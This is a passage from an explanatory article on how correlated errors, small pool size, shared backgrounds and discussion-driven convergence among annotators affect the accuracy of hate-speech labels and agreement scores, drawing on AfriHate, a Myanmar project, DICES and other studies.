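Shared errors are also harder to find. Many projects ask an adjudicator to review only the posts on which annotators disagreed. That adjudicator would see 96 of the 104 wrong labels if errors were independent, but only 48 of the 152 with the shared judgments, because all the annotators chose the same wrong label for the other 104.

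More annotators of the same kind would help only a little. With five, the majority would still be wrong on about 12.9% of posts. The error rate could not fall below 10% with any number of annotators, because they share a single judgment on half the posts and that judgment is wrong a fifth of the time.

Nobody could detect the problem from the 84% agreement rate alone. Three independent annotators who each erred on about 9% of posts would also agree 84% of the time, and their majority would be wrong on only about 2%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that agreement between positively correlated annotators sets only an upper limit on their average accuracy. In the example, that limit rises from 89% to 95%, although true accuracy stays at 80%.

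Some projects try to save money by collecting votes on a text only until one answer leads by a fixed margin. Simulations in *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) suggest that unequal skill among annotators has little effect on this method's accuracy. When annotators were right 75% of the time on average, the method's predicted accuracy was 96.4%, and results stayed within 0.6 points of that even when individual accuracy ranged from 51% to 99%. Correlated votes were more damaging because they reached the margin too soon, which ended the voting.

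### Majority votes and correlated juries

The formula for the effective number applies to averages, but most projects take a majority vote. The theory of majority votes starts from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors vote independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the majority verdict becomes more accurate as the jury grows, approaching certainty.

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's jury theorem can still hold when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation stays below a limit. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) reports that this limit gets stricter as the jury grows.

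Kaniovski also shows that the correlation between pairs of votes does not determine how accurate the majority is. In one of his examples, three jurors are each right 75% of the time, and their votes have a correlation of 0.2. If their votes were independent, the majority would be right 84.4% of the time. With the correlation, it could be right anywhere from 70% to 90%.

The range is so wide because the same pairwise figures are compatible with different patterns of error. In both extreme cases, any two jurors are wrong together on 10% of questions. In the best case, every pair is wrong on the same 10%, so the majority is wrong only on those questions. In the worst case, each pair is wrong on a different 10%, so the majority is wrong on 30%, more often than a single juror would be. An annotator pool could resemble the worst case if A and B went to the same school, B and C belonged to the same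 party, and A and C came from the same town.

Enlarging a correlated jury can also make it less accurate. Kaniovski derives a formula for juries whose only dependence is between pairs of jurors. Under this formula, a majority vote of three jurors who are each right 75% of the time is less accurate than one of them alone when the correlation exceeds one third. Adding more jurors can keep lowering accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size, after which it raises accuracy. Kaniovski's other theorem describes a pattern of votes in which correlation does not affect the majority's accuracy. For yes/no labels, the effective number is therefore a rough guide to how much a pool loses to correlation, but it cannot predict the error rate of the gold labels.

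### Can a project measure its own correlation?

To calculate $r$, a project has to know when its annotators are wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, knew this because 100 people had labeled each test item, and their majority label served as the right answer. The annotators being tested were nine language models from seven developers, which judged how one sentence related to another.

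The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not have raised that number above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Items that everyone finds hard could produce some of the correlation, but Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on that dataset, depending on how finely he graded difficulty.

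Kohli also gives effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators across three datasets, so their errors were less correlated than the models' errors. But these annotators came from a large crowd and had presumably never met. Errors among colleagues or fellow activists could easily be more correlated.

Software can recover little of this loss. The Dawid-Skene method, a standard approach, estimates each annotator's error rates from the pattern of votes and gives more weight to the more accurate annotators. In Kohli's tests, this and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019) argue in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* that existing methods take too little account of correlation, and they propose a model that includes it.

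Yes/no votes from three annotators provide too little information to estimate how far the annotators share their mistakes. The votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. A Dawid–Skene model with independent errors needs all seven to estimate the prevalence of harm and two error rates for each annotator, which leaves none for the correlation between their errors. A small team therefore has to judge the likely correlation from what it knows about the annotators, such as where they studied and whether they discussed the posts.

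### The same people on every text

A dataset can have too few independent judgments even if its annotators have never met. If the same few people label every text, each person's habits are repeated across thousands of labels. Suppose annotators in a language differ in the share of posts they call hateful, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For three randomly chosen annotators, the choice of people alone gives the average share a standard error of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points. This error is the same whether they label 500 posts or 50,000.

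Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how this affects comparisons between AI models. They simulated evaluations by resampling real ratings. One draw of ratings served as the human standard. A second draw from the same raters stood in for model A's answers, so model A matched people about as closely as possible. Model B was a similar draw with a fixed fraction of its answers changed at random. Because model A was better by construction, they could examine how many ratings a test would need to detect the difference.

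They drew the raters in three ways:

| What the simulation draws | Does a rater keep their habits from text to text? |
|---|---|
| Texts, then one set of raters for all of them | Yes |
| Texts, then a new set of raters for each text | No |
| Batches of texts, then a set of raters for each batch | Within a batch |

The ratings came from three datasets. In DICES, 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The second, D3CODE, is a cross-cultural dataset. The third is a Stanford collection of 107,620 social-media comments, which groups of raters labelled in batches of 20.

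Pandita and colleagues simulated a comparison of two models on DICES, with 30% of model B's answers changed and a budget of 5,000 ratings, 40 on each of 125 conversations. The p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. Both values are below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, but an analyst who ignored the raters' habits would think the evidence much stronger than it is.

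The two methods led to different conclusions when the models differed less, with only 20% of model B's answers being random. The method that drew new raters for each conversation detected a significant difference in accuracy with 25,000 ratings, but the method that kept the same raters detected none even with 50,000.

Including raters' habits in the simulation also raised the best number of raters per conversation. Mean absolute error compares the full spread of people's answers instead of the most common one. With 1,000 ratings in total, this metric gave the lowest p-value at 40 raters per conversation when the simulation left out habits, and at 100 when it included them. Using 100 raters leaves only ten conversations, which is enough here because model B's mistakes are spread randomly across conversations. A real hate-speech filter tends to fail on particular insults, and a sample of ten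 could include none of them.

On the Stanford comments, keeping the same raters within each batch raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. One rating per comment worked best for this measure. With 2,500 comments, the simulation would still draw about 125 raters, one for each batch, so the result is not evidence for relying on a single annotator.

Pandita and colleagues also cut DICES to five raters, kept all 350 conversations and reran the simulations, treating this smaller set as the original dataset. The p-values behaved much like those for the Stanford comments, which have about five ratings each. They suggest that the small number of raters may explain the resemblance.

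This test is the closest to the situation of a small language, but it leaves the main question open. It simulates 100 raters by reusing the same five about 20 times each, so the results cannot show what five other people would have said. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that such oversampling is a poor substitute for collecting many more ratings. A more direct test would draw many different groups of five from the 123 and measure how often the groups favoured the same model.

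### How many raters are enough?

The answer depends on what the ratings are for. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, found that even 5 to 10 ratings per text were too few to compare models reliably on many common measures. With 1,000 texts, a significant result on mean absolute error required at least 25 raters per text. For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per text could help.

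Those numbers are probably optimistic for small pools. Homan and colleagues treated ratings of different texts as independent. They note that this is reasonable when a large pool supplies the ratings and each person rates at most one text. A project in which three people label everything meets neither condition.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reached a lower figure for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether annotators split into opposing camps, and whether groups such as men and women explain the split. They repeatedly sampled different numbers of annotators and checked how much their polarization estimates varied. The estimates became steadier with more annotators, but improved little beyond about 20 per comment.

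The figure of twenty is therefore a guide to measuring divisions of opinion, and is little help in deciding how many people it takes to get a label right. It also rests mainly on DICES, since the other datasets they used have only five or six annotators per comment. Their measure is undefined for a group of two, and they consider it barely useful for a group of three. A project with eight annotators from two regions would have about four from each, just above the size they consider barely useful.

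### Languages with fewer than 20 annotators

The *AfriHate* pools had between 3 and 11 members, so none could have supplied 20 ratings per text even if every member had labelled every text. Eleven annotators would be equivalent to 5.5 independent ones if their errors had a correlation of 0.1, and to about 1.8 if the correlation were 0.5. Such a pool can still produce useful training data, because a filter can learn from labels that are sometimes wrong, but it cannot support a ranking of models with close scores, however many texts it labels.

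These thresholds apply to most languages, because most have more competent readers than a project manages to hire. They arguably wouldn't apply to a pool that included everyone who is qualified. If only eight people in the world could judge a Tigrinya post and all eight had done so, the choice of annotators would add no uncertainty, because there would be no one else to choose. The eight could still share errors.

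A project with ten annotators and money for three labels per text can at least rotate the work among all ten rather than give it all to the same three. In the earlier example, this reduces the standard error from 5.8 points to about 3.2 without more labels. The project should also mix annotators within each batch, because Pandita and colleagues found that giving separate batches to separate groups adds further variation.

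Who the project recruits next can matter more than how many people it recruits. Broomell and Budescu describe a 1978 analysis by Hogarth, which found that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate candidate. Suppose five colleagues have errors with a correlation of 0.5, so that they count as 1.67 independent judgments. A sixth colleague would raise this to 1.71. An equally accurate person from another circle, with errors independent of theirs, would raise it to 2.25, which is more than any number of colleagues could reach.

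That gain applies when ratings are averaged. In a majority vote, the five colleagues would outvote the newcomer on the posts where they shared a mistake, and only the individual annotators' labels would show that someone had read those posts differently.

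## Does high agreement in a small pool show that the labels are right?

When annotators share mistakes, their agreement can rise while their labels get worse. A high agreement score from a small pool could therefore mean that the annotators label accurately or that they make the same mistakes. *AfriHate* and a project in Myanmar both reported high agreement from small pools, and both published enough numbers for others to check how much the scores show about whether the labels are right.

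### The AfriHate pools

Muhammad and colleagues trained native speakers, three or four of whom labelled each tweet while a language lead checked quality. A tweet received a label if two of three annotators, or three of four, voted for it. In Hausa and seven other languages, annotators had pre-selected tweets that looked hateful or abusive, and this selection counted as an extra vote. The team measured agreement with free-marginal κ.

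| Language | Annotators in pool | Votes per tweet | Tweets pre-selected | Free-marginal κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.81 |
| Zulu | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.81 |
| Hausa | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Twi | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.65 |
| Xhosa | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.62 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.61 |
| Yorùbá | 4 | 4 | No | 0.68 |
| Swahili | 5 | 3 | No | 0.55 |
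| Igbo | 6 | 3 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Algerian Arabic | 7 | 3 | No | 0.68 |
| Somali | 7 | 4 | No | 0.46 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 4 | No | 0.46 |
| Oromo | 9 | 4 | No | 0.63 |
| Amharic | 11 | 4 | No | 0.63 |

The seven languages with three annotators each have an average κ of about 0.71, and the other eight average about 0.61. The paper does not report these averages, which are unweighted means of the scores in the table. The difference is not enough to show that people in very small pools generally agree more, though they might if they know each other and think alike.

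The table doesn't support that conclusion, because all seven of the three-person pools worked on pre-selected tweets. Igbo is the only language that had both pre-selection and a larger pool, and with six annotators its κ was 0.80, almost the highest in the table. The average κ is about 0.73 for the eight languages with pre-selection and about 0.58 for the seven without it. Among the seven without pre-selection, pool sizes range from 4 to 11 and have almost no correlation with κ (−0.05).

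Pre-selection could well raise agreement, since it favours blatant insults over ambiguous ones. Muhammad and colleagues suggest it as the reason for the high Hausa and Zulu scores, but it may not be the whole explanation. About 60% of the Hausa tweets and 54% of the Zulu tweets were still labelled neutral, and Moroccan Arabic scored only 0.61 with pre-selection and three annotators. The annotators and tweets also differed between languages, so 15 scores are too few to separate the possible causes.

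There is also a statistical reason to doubt that small size alone raises agreement. If all 11 Amharic annotators had labelled the same tweets, three chosen at random would on average agree with each other as often as the whole pool does. A pool of three will tend to agree more only if the project recruited people who are more alike than a larger group would be, or if the three talk to each other more than 11 would.

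The level of agreement also depends on the formula used. In Twi, 84% of the tweets have the gold label "abusive", and free-marginal κ does not correct for how easy it is to agree on such a common label. If chance agreement is instead calculated from the shares of each gold label, κ for Twi falls from 0.75 to about 0.40, while κ for Amharic, where the three labels are more evenly spread, stays at about 0.62. The three Twi annotators therefore seem to agree more than the 11 Amharic annotators under the first formula but less under the second. The Twi estimate is rough and probably a little too low, because gold labels tend to be more lopsided than the individual votes behind them.

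A high overall score can also hide disagreement about hate. Only 147 of the 4,308 Zulu tweets have the gold label "hate". If one of the three annotators had disagreed with the other two on all 147, κ would be only about 0.03 lower than if all three had agreed. The Zulu score of 0.81 therefore mostly measures how well the annotators separated abusive tweets from neutral ones.

If the guidelines allow only one right answer for each tweet, agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy. With three categories, a κ of 0.46 means that an average pair of annotators gave the same label to 64% of tweets. When two annotators disagree, at least one of the labels is wrong. The average Somali or Tigrinya annotator can therefore have been right on at most 82% of tweets, because that is the 64% on which a pair agreed plus half of the remaining 36%. For Kinyarwanda and Zulu, the limit is about 94%. High agreement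 makes it possible that most of the labels are right, but it doesn't show that they are.

### Four rounds of labelling in Myanmar

*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* describes a project in which Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues recruited eight native Burmese speakers before Myanmar's 2020 election, through Facebook pages about politics and society. An expert in Myanmar politics trained the speakers in a 90-minute video call, and they then worked in four fixed pairs for four rounds. In each round, both partners separately labelled the same 100 posts, all containing a term from lists of Burmese hate words. They then discussed their disagreements with each other and the trainer.

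Average agreement between partners rose from 68.75% in the first round to 93% in the fourth. The team then divided the remaining posts among the eight annotators, with one person labelling each post. Assuming every pair received different posts, the paired rounds covered 1,600 of the 5,646 posts, so about 72% of the dataset was labelled by only one person. The main reason to trust those labels is the 93% agreement the annotators reached in the fourth round, when they worked in pairs.

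The paper also lists how many posts each person marked as hate. Each cell in this table gives the two partners' counts out of 100.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 60 and 76 | 19 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 12 and 4 |
| Pair 2 | 59 and 13 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 4 and 6 |
| Pair 3 | 10 and 17 | 5 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 9 and 6 |
| Pair 4 | 17 and 34 | 0 and 13 | 5 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
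| Average | 36% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

For round four, the paper reports that the second member of pair 2 marked six posts as hate and 96 as not hate. That adds up to 102, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

Two people who each mark very few posts as hate will agree on most posts, even if they disagree about which ones are hateful. We can estimate from the counts how much of the rise in agreement this explains. In round one, the members of pair 1 marked 60% and 76% of posts as hate. If they had done so regardless of content, they would have agreed on "hate" for 45.6% of posts (0.60 × 0.76) and on "not hate" for 9.6% (0.40 × 0.24), or about 55% in total. Averaged across all four pairs, this chance agreement rose from about 59% in round one to 90% in round four. That is an increase of 31 percentage points, while actual agreement rose by only 24.

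Agreement corrected for chance rose from about 0.24 to about 0.31, or to 0.28 if the misprinted count should be four instead of six. These scores are approximate because they combine the averages for the four pairs instead of using a separate κ for each. With so few hateful posts in the last round, a change this small could easily be luck.

Agreement seems to have fallen on the posts that mattered most, those marked as hate. When one partner marked a post as hate, the other had marked it too about 56% of the time in round one and about 35% in round four, although the second figure rests on only 43 marks. The members of pair 4 agreed on 98 of their last 100 posts, but all 98 were posts that neither had marked as hate. Only one of them marked the remaining two as hate.

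Nkemelu and colleagues chose percentage agreement because κ drops to zero when partners disagree about the only hateful post in a batch. That objection is fair, but percentage agreement has the opposite fault, because it is very high in the same situation. Reporting how often partners agreed on hateful posts would have avoided both problems.

The labels may have improved a great deal. The team had shuffled the posts beforehand, so later batches should have contained about as much hate as the first. The drop from 36% to 6% after a single discussion must therefore come mainly from the annotators changing their standard. Perhaps most of the hate labels in round one were false alarms. The guidelines excluded attacks on the army or on government policy, and a new annotator could easily have marked any vicious post as hate. But annotators who had learned to overlook veiled hate would have produced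 much the same numbers, and no outside group relabelled the posts to check.

In round two, all eight annotators marked fewer posts than either member of their pair had marked in round one, so they weren't simply giving in to their partners. In pair 2, the partners went from 59 and 13 posts to 3 and 2. Something all four pairs shared probably caused the shift, most likely the guidelines or the trainer, who took part in the discussions. Nkemelu and colleagues gave the trainer that role to stop a pair from being consistently wrong. This would work well if the trainer's judgment was good, but any blind spot the trainer had could have spread to all eight annotators.

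### Why agreement rises

Annotators who discuss their disagreements may learn from each other, as the Myanmar team intended. For example, one may know the history behind a phrase that the other took for harmless. They may also just learn to predict each other's labels. *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people recorded behaviour, separated these effects by comparing their records with a correct record.

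| What observers learned about their work | Agreement with partner | Agreement with the correct record |
|---|---|---|
| How well they matched their partner and the correct record | Rose | Rose |
| Only how well they matched their partner | Rose | Fell |
| Nothing | Fell | Fell |

The middle row is worrying for a small annotator pool, because observers who knew only how well they matched their partner came to agree more but became less accurate. Their task was quite different from judging hate speech, but annotators have a similar incentive when a project tells them their agreement score and asks them to improve it. Whether the Myanmar discussions were more like the top row or the middle row depends on how often the trainer knew the right answer.

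Partners can also develop a standard that other raters don't share. In *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, a master's thesis from the 1970s, Beth Wildman had 16 students watch videotapes of nursery-school children and record disruptive behaviour. Observers agreed with their own partner about 70% of the time, but with members of other pairs trained the same way only 62% of the time.

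Half of Wildman's pairs of observers had learned the rules from one trainer, and the others had worked them out themselves. Both groups averaged 66% agreement, yet the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour. Two annotator pools could likewise have the same κ while one called far more posts hateful. Wildman also found that agreement was higher when observers knew someone was checking it (68%) than when they didn't (64%). The Myanmar annotators knew during the four rounds that their partner had the same posts, but afterwards they worked alone.

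A recent project in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, shows how hard it can be to recognise convergence from the scores. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native speakers from one university, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The labels were for sentiment rather than harm, but the pool was typical of small languages. The software recorded when each student submitted each label.

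Free-marginal κ was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. It also fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a decline in quality. They recommend short deadlines for each batch and, where possible, sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets at the same time.

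Following that advice would probably raise κ, but it is less clear that it would improve the labels. The tweets labelled far apart in time came mostly from later batches, when the students had exams and deadlines and two of them had begun repeating the same label many times in a row. Tiredness may explain much of the drop. But 0.98 is also remarkably high for a task in which people often struggled to tell negative tweets from neutral ones. The software hid each person's labels from the others, but timestamps can't show whether people in the same room were talking. If they were, the 0.98 reflects one joint judgment, and the 0.65 is a better measure of how much three people agree. Nobody compared either set of labels with a trusted answer.

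Agreement can rise just because the project has given the annotators easier texts. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three annotators looked for arguments that leave a premise unstated, and their agreement (Krippendorff's α) rose from 0.018 on the first set of texts to 0.454 on the third. The sharpest rise came after the team restricted the task to controversial content. The annotators had also begun writing out the premises and conclusion of each argument, so they may have improved, but we can't tell by how much from scores on different sets of texts.

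Changing the question can also raise agreement. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), agreement among annotators of anti-autistic speech rose from worse than chance to moderate as the researchers revised the labels. Agreement was highest when annotators made a yes-or-no choice and lowest when they compared texts. A project that drops a difficult distinction, such as hate versus abuse, can therefore expect higher agreement even if its annotators' judgment doesn't improve.

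### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that a project could check:

| Why agreement rose | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Annotators learned to recognise harm | They match trusted answers more often, including on posts they have never discussed |
| Partners adopted a private standard | Partners agree more, but people from different pairs do not |
| Everyone adopted the trainer's view | All the pairs agree, but a qualified person whom someone else trained does not |
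| The posts became easier | Annotators still disagree when they label posts like those in the first batch |
| Annotators marked fewer posts as harmful | Percentage agreement rises, but agreement on harmful posts does not |

The Myanmar team could have tested whether pairs of annotators had developed private standards, at no extra cost, by switching partners before round four. If annotators agreed on hateful posts as often with their new partners as with their old ones, private standards would be an unlikely explanation for the agreement. This test works less well in a pool of three, because all three annotators usually take part in the same discussion.

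Trusted answers are harder to get because the people who could supply them are often the annotators. One option is to write test sentences that are clearly hateful or clearly harmless, as Ng and colleagues did for the languages of Singapore. These can show when annotators have stopped noticing obvious hate. They are less useful for veiled insults, which annotators in a close-knit pool are most likely to mislabel.

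A new annotator can expose a view that the others have come to share, but the disagreement alone doesn't show who is right. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, researchers analysed disagreements from earlier rounds and refined a rule that separates texts displaying stigma from texts that only discuss it. If a new annotator on such a team found stigma in far more texts than the others did, the newcomer might not have absorbed the rule, or the others might be classifying too many texts as discussion. Someone would have to reread the disputed texts to find out.

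To check whether the posts became easier, a project can hold back some posts from the first batch and mix them into the last. This is better than reusing posts the annotators have discussed, because they may remember what they decided. If they also agree on the held-back posts, easier material can't explain the rise in agreement.

Deciding in advance how many rounds of relabelling there will be also helps. A team that keeps discussing and relabelling until κ passes a target will probably reach it, whether its annotators are learning or giving in. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a more informative procedure. Two people judged 120 records of AI agents at work, and on one question they agreed on only 65% of the records. Both relabelled that question once, independently, and agreement rose to 74%, with a κ of just 0.31. They settled the remaining disagreements in a meeting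 rather than running more rounds to reach a target, but kept their original labels.

Keeping the original labels matters even more in a pool of three. Once all three annotators have discussed a post, none of them can give a fresh opinion on it, so the labels they gave beforehand are the only evidence of what each thought independently.

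## Whose judgment is missing when annotators come from one circle?

Annotators from one circle may think much alike even if they never discuss a post. How the project recruited them largely determines whose judgment is missing.

### How recruitment creates a circle

Each kind of recruiter reaches a different circle. Lecturers ask their students, as may have happened in the Setswana project. An NGO asks its staff, who may know one region's conflict well but little about another's. A team that trains people in person will find most of them in one city. When recruits suggest friends, which researchers call snowball recruitment, the pool narrows further.

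Suppose a fifth of a language's qualified speakers belong to a minority that is the target of much of the hate. The table shows how often a pool of annotators would include nobody from that minority. For the referral column, we assume that the project picks the first annotator at random, each annotator recommends the next, and people from the majority recommend another member of the majority nine times in ten.

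| Pool size | Random recruitment | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 65% |
| 5 | 33% | 52% |
| 11 | 9% | 28% |

Chance alone would leave the minority out of about half of all three-person pools. Referral matters more in larger pools, because it removes much of the advantage they would otherwise have in including the minority.

Annotators of different genders and from different countries can still belong to one circle. The five annotators in *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) came from Latin American and European countries and included men, a woman and a non-binary person. But all five were computing or language researchers, aged 26 to 45, who lived in Europe and already knew hate-speech research.

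### How a shared background changes labels

The simplest effect is that annotators don't recognize other people's insults, as with the Kano annotators and *aboki*. They can also mistake a neutral word for an insult. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paki", which is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain.

Annotators may not notice that they lack the relevant knowledge. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked people in 21 countries to rate English comments and let them say when they did not understand one. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. It seems unlikely that Americans understood American comments less well than Nigerians did. They were probably more willing to admit confusion, or more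 aware that they were missing something. How often annotators say they don't understand is therefore a poor test of whether a pool has the knowledge it needs.

Belonging to a group can make people more alert to attacks on it. Goyal and colleagues found, for instance, that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than others do (cited in Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*). Hostility to a group can have the opposite effect. Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic (summarised in Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023, *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*).

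Activist networks and party-linked organisations recruit people who agree with them, so annotators drawn from one such group share politics that can affect their labels. When Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 crowd workers label tweets to women in public life, the workers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes affected how much they labelled as hate and how often they matched the expert labels. Three of the researchers had produced those expert labels, so the standard also came from a small circle. Gender may matter less than attitudes to women. In a German study that Hettiachchi and colleagues describe, 40 men and 40 women judged 400 statements about women in much the same way, especially the most extreme ones.

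People also differ in how much insult they tolerate. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that teenagers and young adults generally labelled less content as hate than other annotators did, while middle-aged and older people labelled more, as did religious annotators. A pool of students may therefore label less content as hate than the wider community would, even if they know every insult.

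### One annotator from each ethnic group

These studies mostly concern English and people in rich countries. Few projects seem to record annotators' ethnicity, religion or region in places where hate is based on them. Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 75 hate-speech datasets in eight languages and found that English ones systematically lacked information about where annotators came from. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos complain that researchers often leave out annotators' characteristics or publish only the gold labels.

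Few small annotator pools are as deliberately mixed as the one Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) hired for *NaijaHate*, a study of Nigerian tweets. A Hausa, a Yoruba, an Igbo and a Fulani annotator, two women and two men, labeled 35,976 tweets. Three of them labeled each tweet, and all three agreed 90% of the time, though most of the tweets came from a random sample in which about 98% were neither hateful nor offensive.

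Only three of the four annotators labelled each tweet, so every tweet lacked a label from one of the four groups. If the work rotated evenly, the Fulani annotator did not label a quarter of the tweets about Fulani herdsmen and could be outvoted on the rest. The design also cannot show whether ethnicity affected the labels, because with one annotator per group, a group's view cannbe distinguished from that person's own. Separating the two would take several annotators from each group, which few projects in small languages can afford.

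### What larger pools suggest a small one would miss

Some projects in widely spoken languages have recruited enough people to compare groups. One such project produced the 350 DICES conversations used in the earlier simulations. In these conversations, users tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the United States, roughly balanced by ethnicity and age, and kept the ratings of 104 after quality checks.

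In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called the exchange unsafe, but only 36% of the 25 White raters did. From these rates we can estimate what a pool of three would have decided:

| | Three White raters | Three Black raters |
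|---|---|---|
| Majority says unsafe | 30% | 78% |
| Nobody says unsafe | 26% | 3% |

In about a quarter of all-White pools, nobody would have flagged the conversation, so even publishing every annotator's labels would not have revealed a problem. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation to illustrate a large difference, and most conversations presumably divide people less. In their analysis of all the ratings, ethnicity often mattered in combination with other traits. For example, South Asian and East Asian women gave ratings that neither ethnicity nor gender alone predicted.

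A small circle can flag more harm than a large, mixed crowd. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority label differed from the label given by in-house safety experts on 34% of conversations. Only the experts judged the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. The experts may have known of dangers that most people overlook, or applied company rules that few of the raters shared.

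D3CODE covers a wider range of annotators but has fewer ratings per comment from each group. Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people from eight world regions, and each rated the offensiveness of 40 of about 4,500 English comments. Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned religion, gender or sexual orientation. One comment complaining about transgender athletes was offensive to most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries, but not to most raters in the other four regions. However, as few as three people in each region rated a comment, so a single comment is weak evidence of a cultural difference, and the overall pattern is more reliable.

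All the annotators in *D3CODE* read English, which excludes people who use only their own language online. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) had the same limitation, since people in five English-speaking countries labelled its 1,580 posts. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) addressed this by translating the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. They had at least five native speakers from one country per language label each meme.

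| Country | Memes labelled as hate |
|---|---|
| China | 63% |
| India | 60% |
| Germany | 59% |
| Mexico | 55% |
| United States | 51% |

The gold labels of two countries matched on 74% of memes on average, ranging from 67% for the United States and India to 78% for the United States and Germany. For comparison, Bui and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of five labels at random from all the countries. These groups matched on 79% of memes, and the difference of five percentage points is statistically significant. But even the random groups disagreed on 21% of memes, so much of the disagreement between any two panels of five depends on who happens to be on them.

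We can calculate from the shares for India and the United States that the Indian panels labelled about 21% of memes as hate when the American panels did not, and that the reverse happened for about 12%. If the groups were random, each figure would be about 10.5%. Most of the additional disagreement therefore came from memes that only the Indian panels considered hateful, which is consistent with a lower tolerance for insult.

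Differences in knowledge also played a part. One meme joked about arriving in Cologne "just in time" for New Year. Only the German annotators labelled it as hate, presumably because they remembered the sexual assaults there on New Year's Eve 2015 and the anger at refugees that followed. Bui and colleagues also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the disagreements between those countries. About 85% of the reasons they gave concerned social norms, history, stereotypes or sensitivity about minorities, while 10% concerned ambiguity and 5% language errors. This suggests that most of the disagreements were cultural, although people recruited for their knowledge of two cultures may be inclined to give cultural explanations.

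None of these projects measured the divisions that often matter most among speakers of a small language. Davani and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they did not examine caste. If five American panellists can miss what five Germans see, three annotators from one clan or town could plausibly miss as much about their neighbours, but nobody can estimate the size of that effect from these figures.

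### Finding circles in the labels themselves

When a project has not recorded who its annotators are, it can look for annotators who label similarly. Wich, Al Kuwatly and Groh (2020) did this in *Investigating Annotator Bias with a Graph-Based Approach* for 4,053 crowd workers who had marked personal attacks in about 116,000 Wikipedia comments.

Wich and colleagues drew a network in which each point was an annotator and a line joined any two who had labelled at least one comment in common. The line was stronger if the two agreed more often. They tried four measures of strength, including Cohen's κ, Krippendorff's α and their own formula, which gave more weight to pairs with many comments in common. They then used the Louvain method, a standard algorithm, to sort annotators into communities with stronger lines within them than between them. They kept communities of at least 250 people and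 trained a separate classifier on each one's majority labels.

Their own formula produced three such communities. Agreement within each community (α) ranged from 0.40 to 0.49, compared with 0.46 among all annotators. Each community's classifier predicted that community's labels best, but its lead over the next best classifier was at most 0.1 points of macro F1 on a 100-point scale. The communities therefore made little difference to what a classifier learned, at least for personal attacks in English. Communities might matter more for ethnic insults that only some annotators understand.

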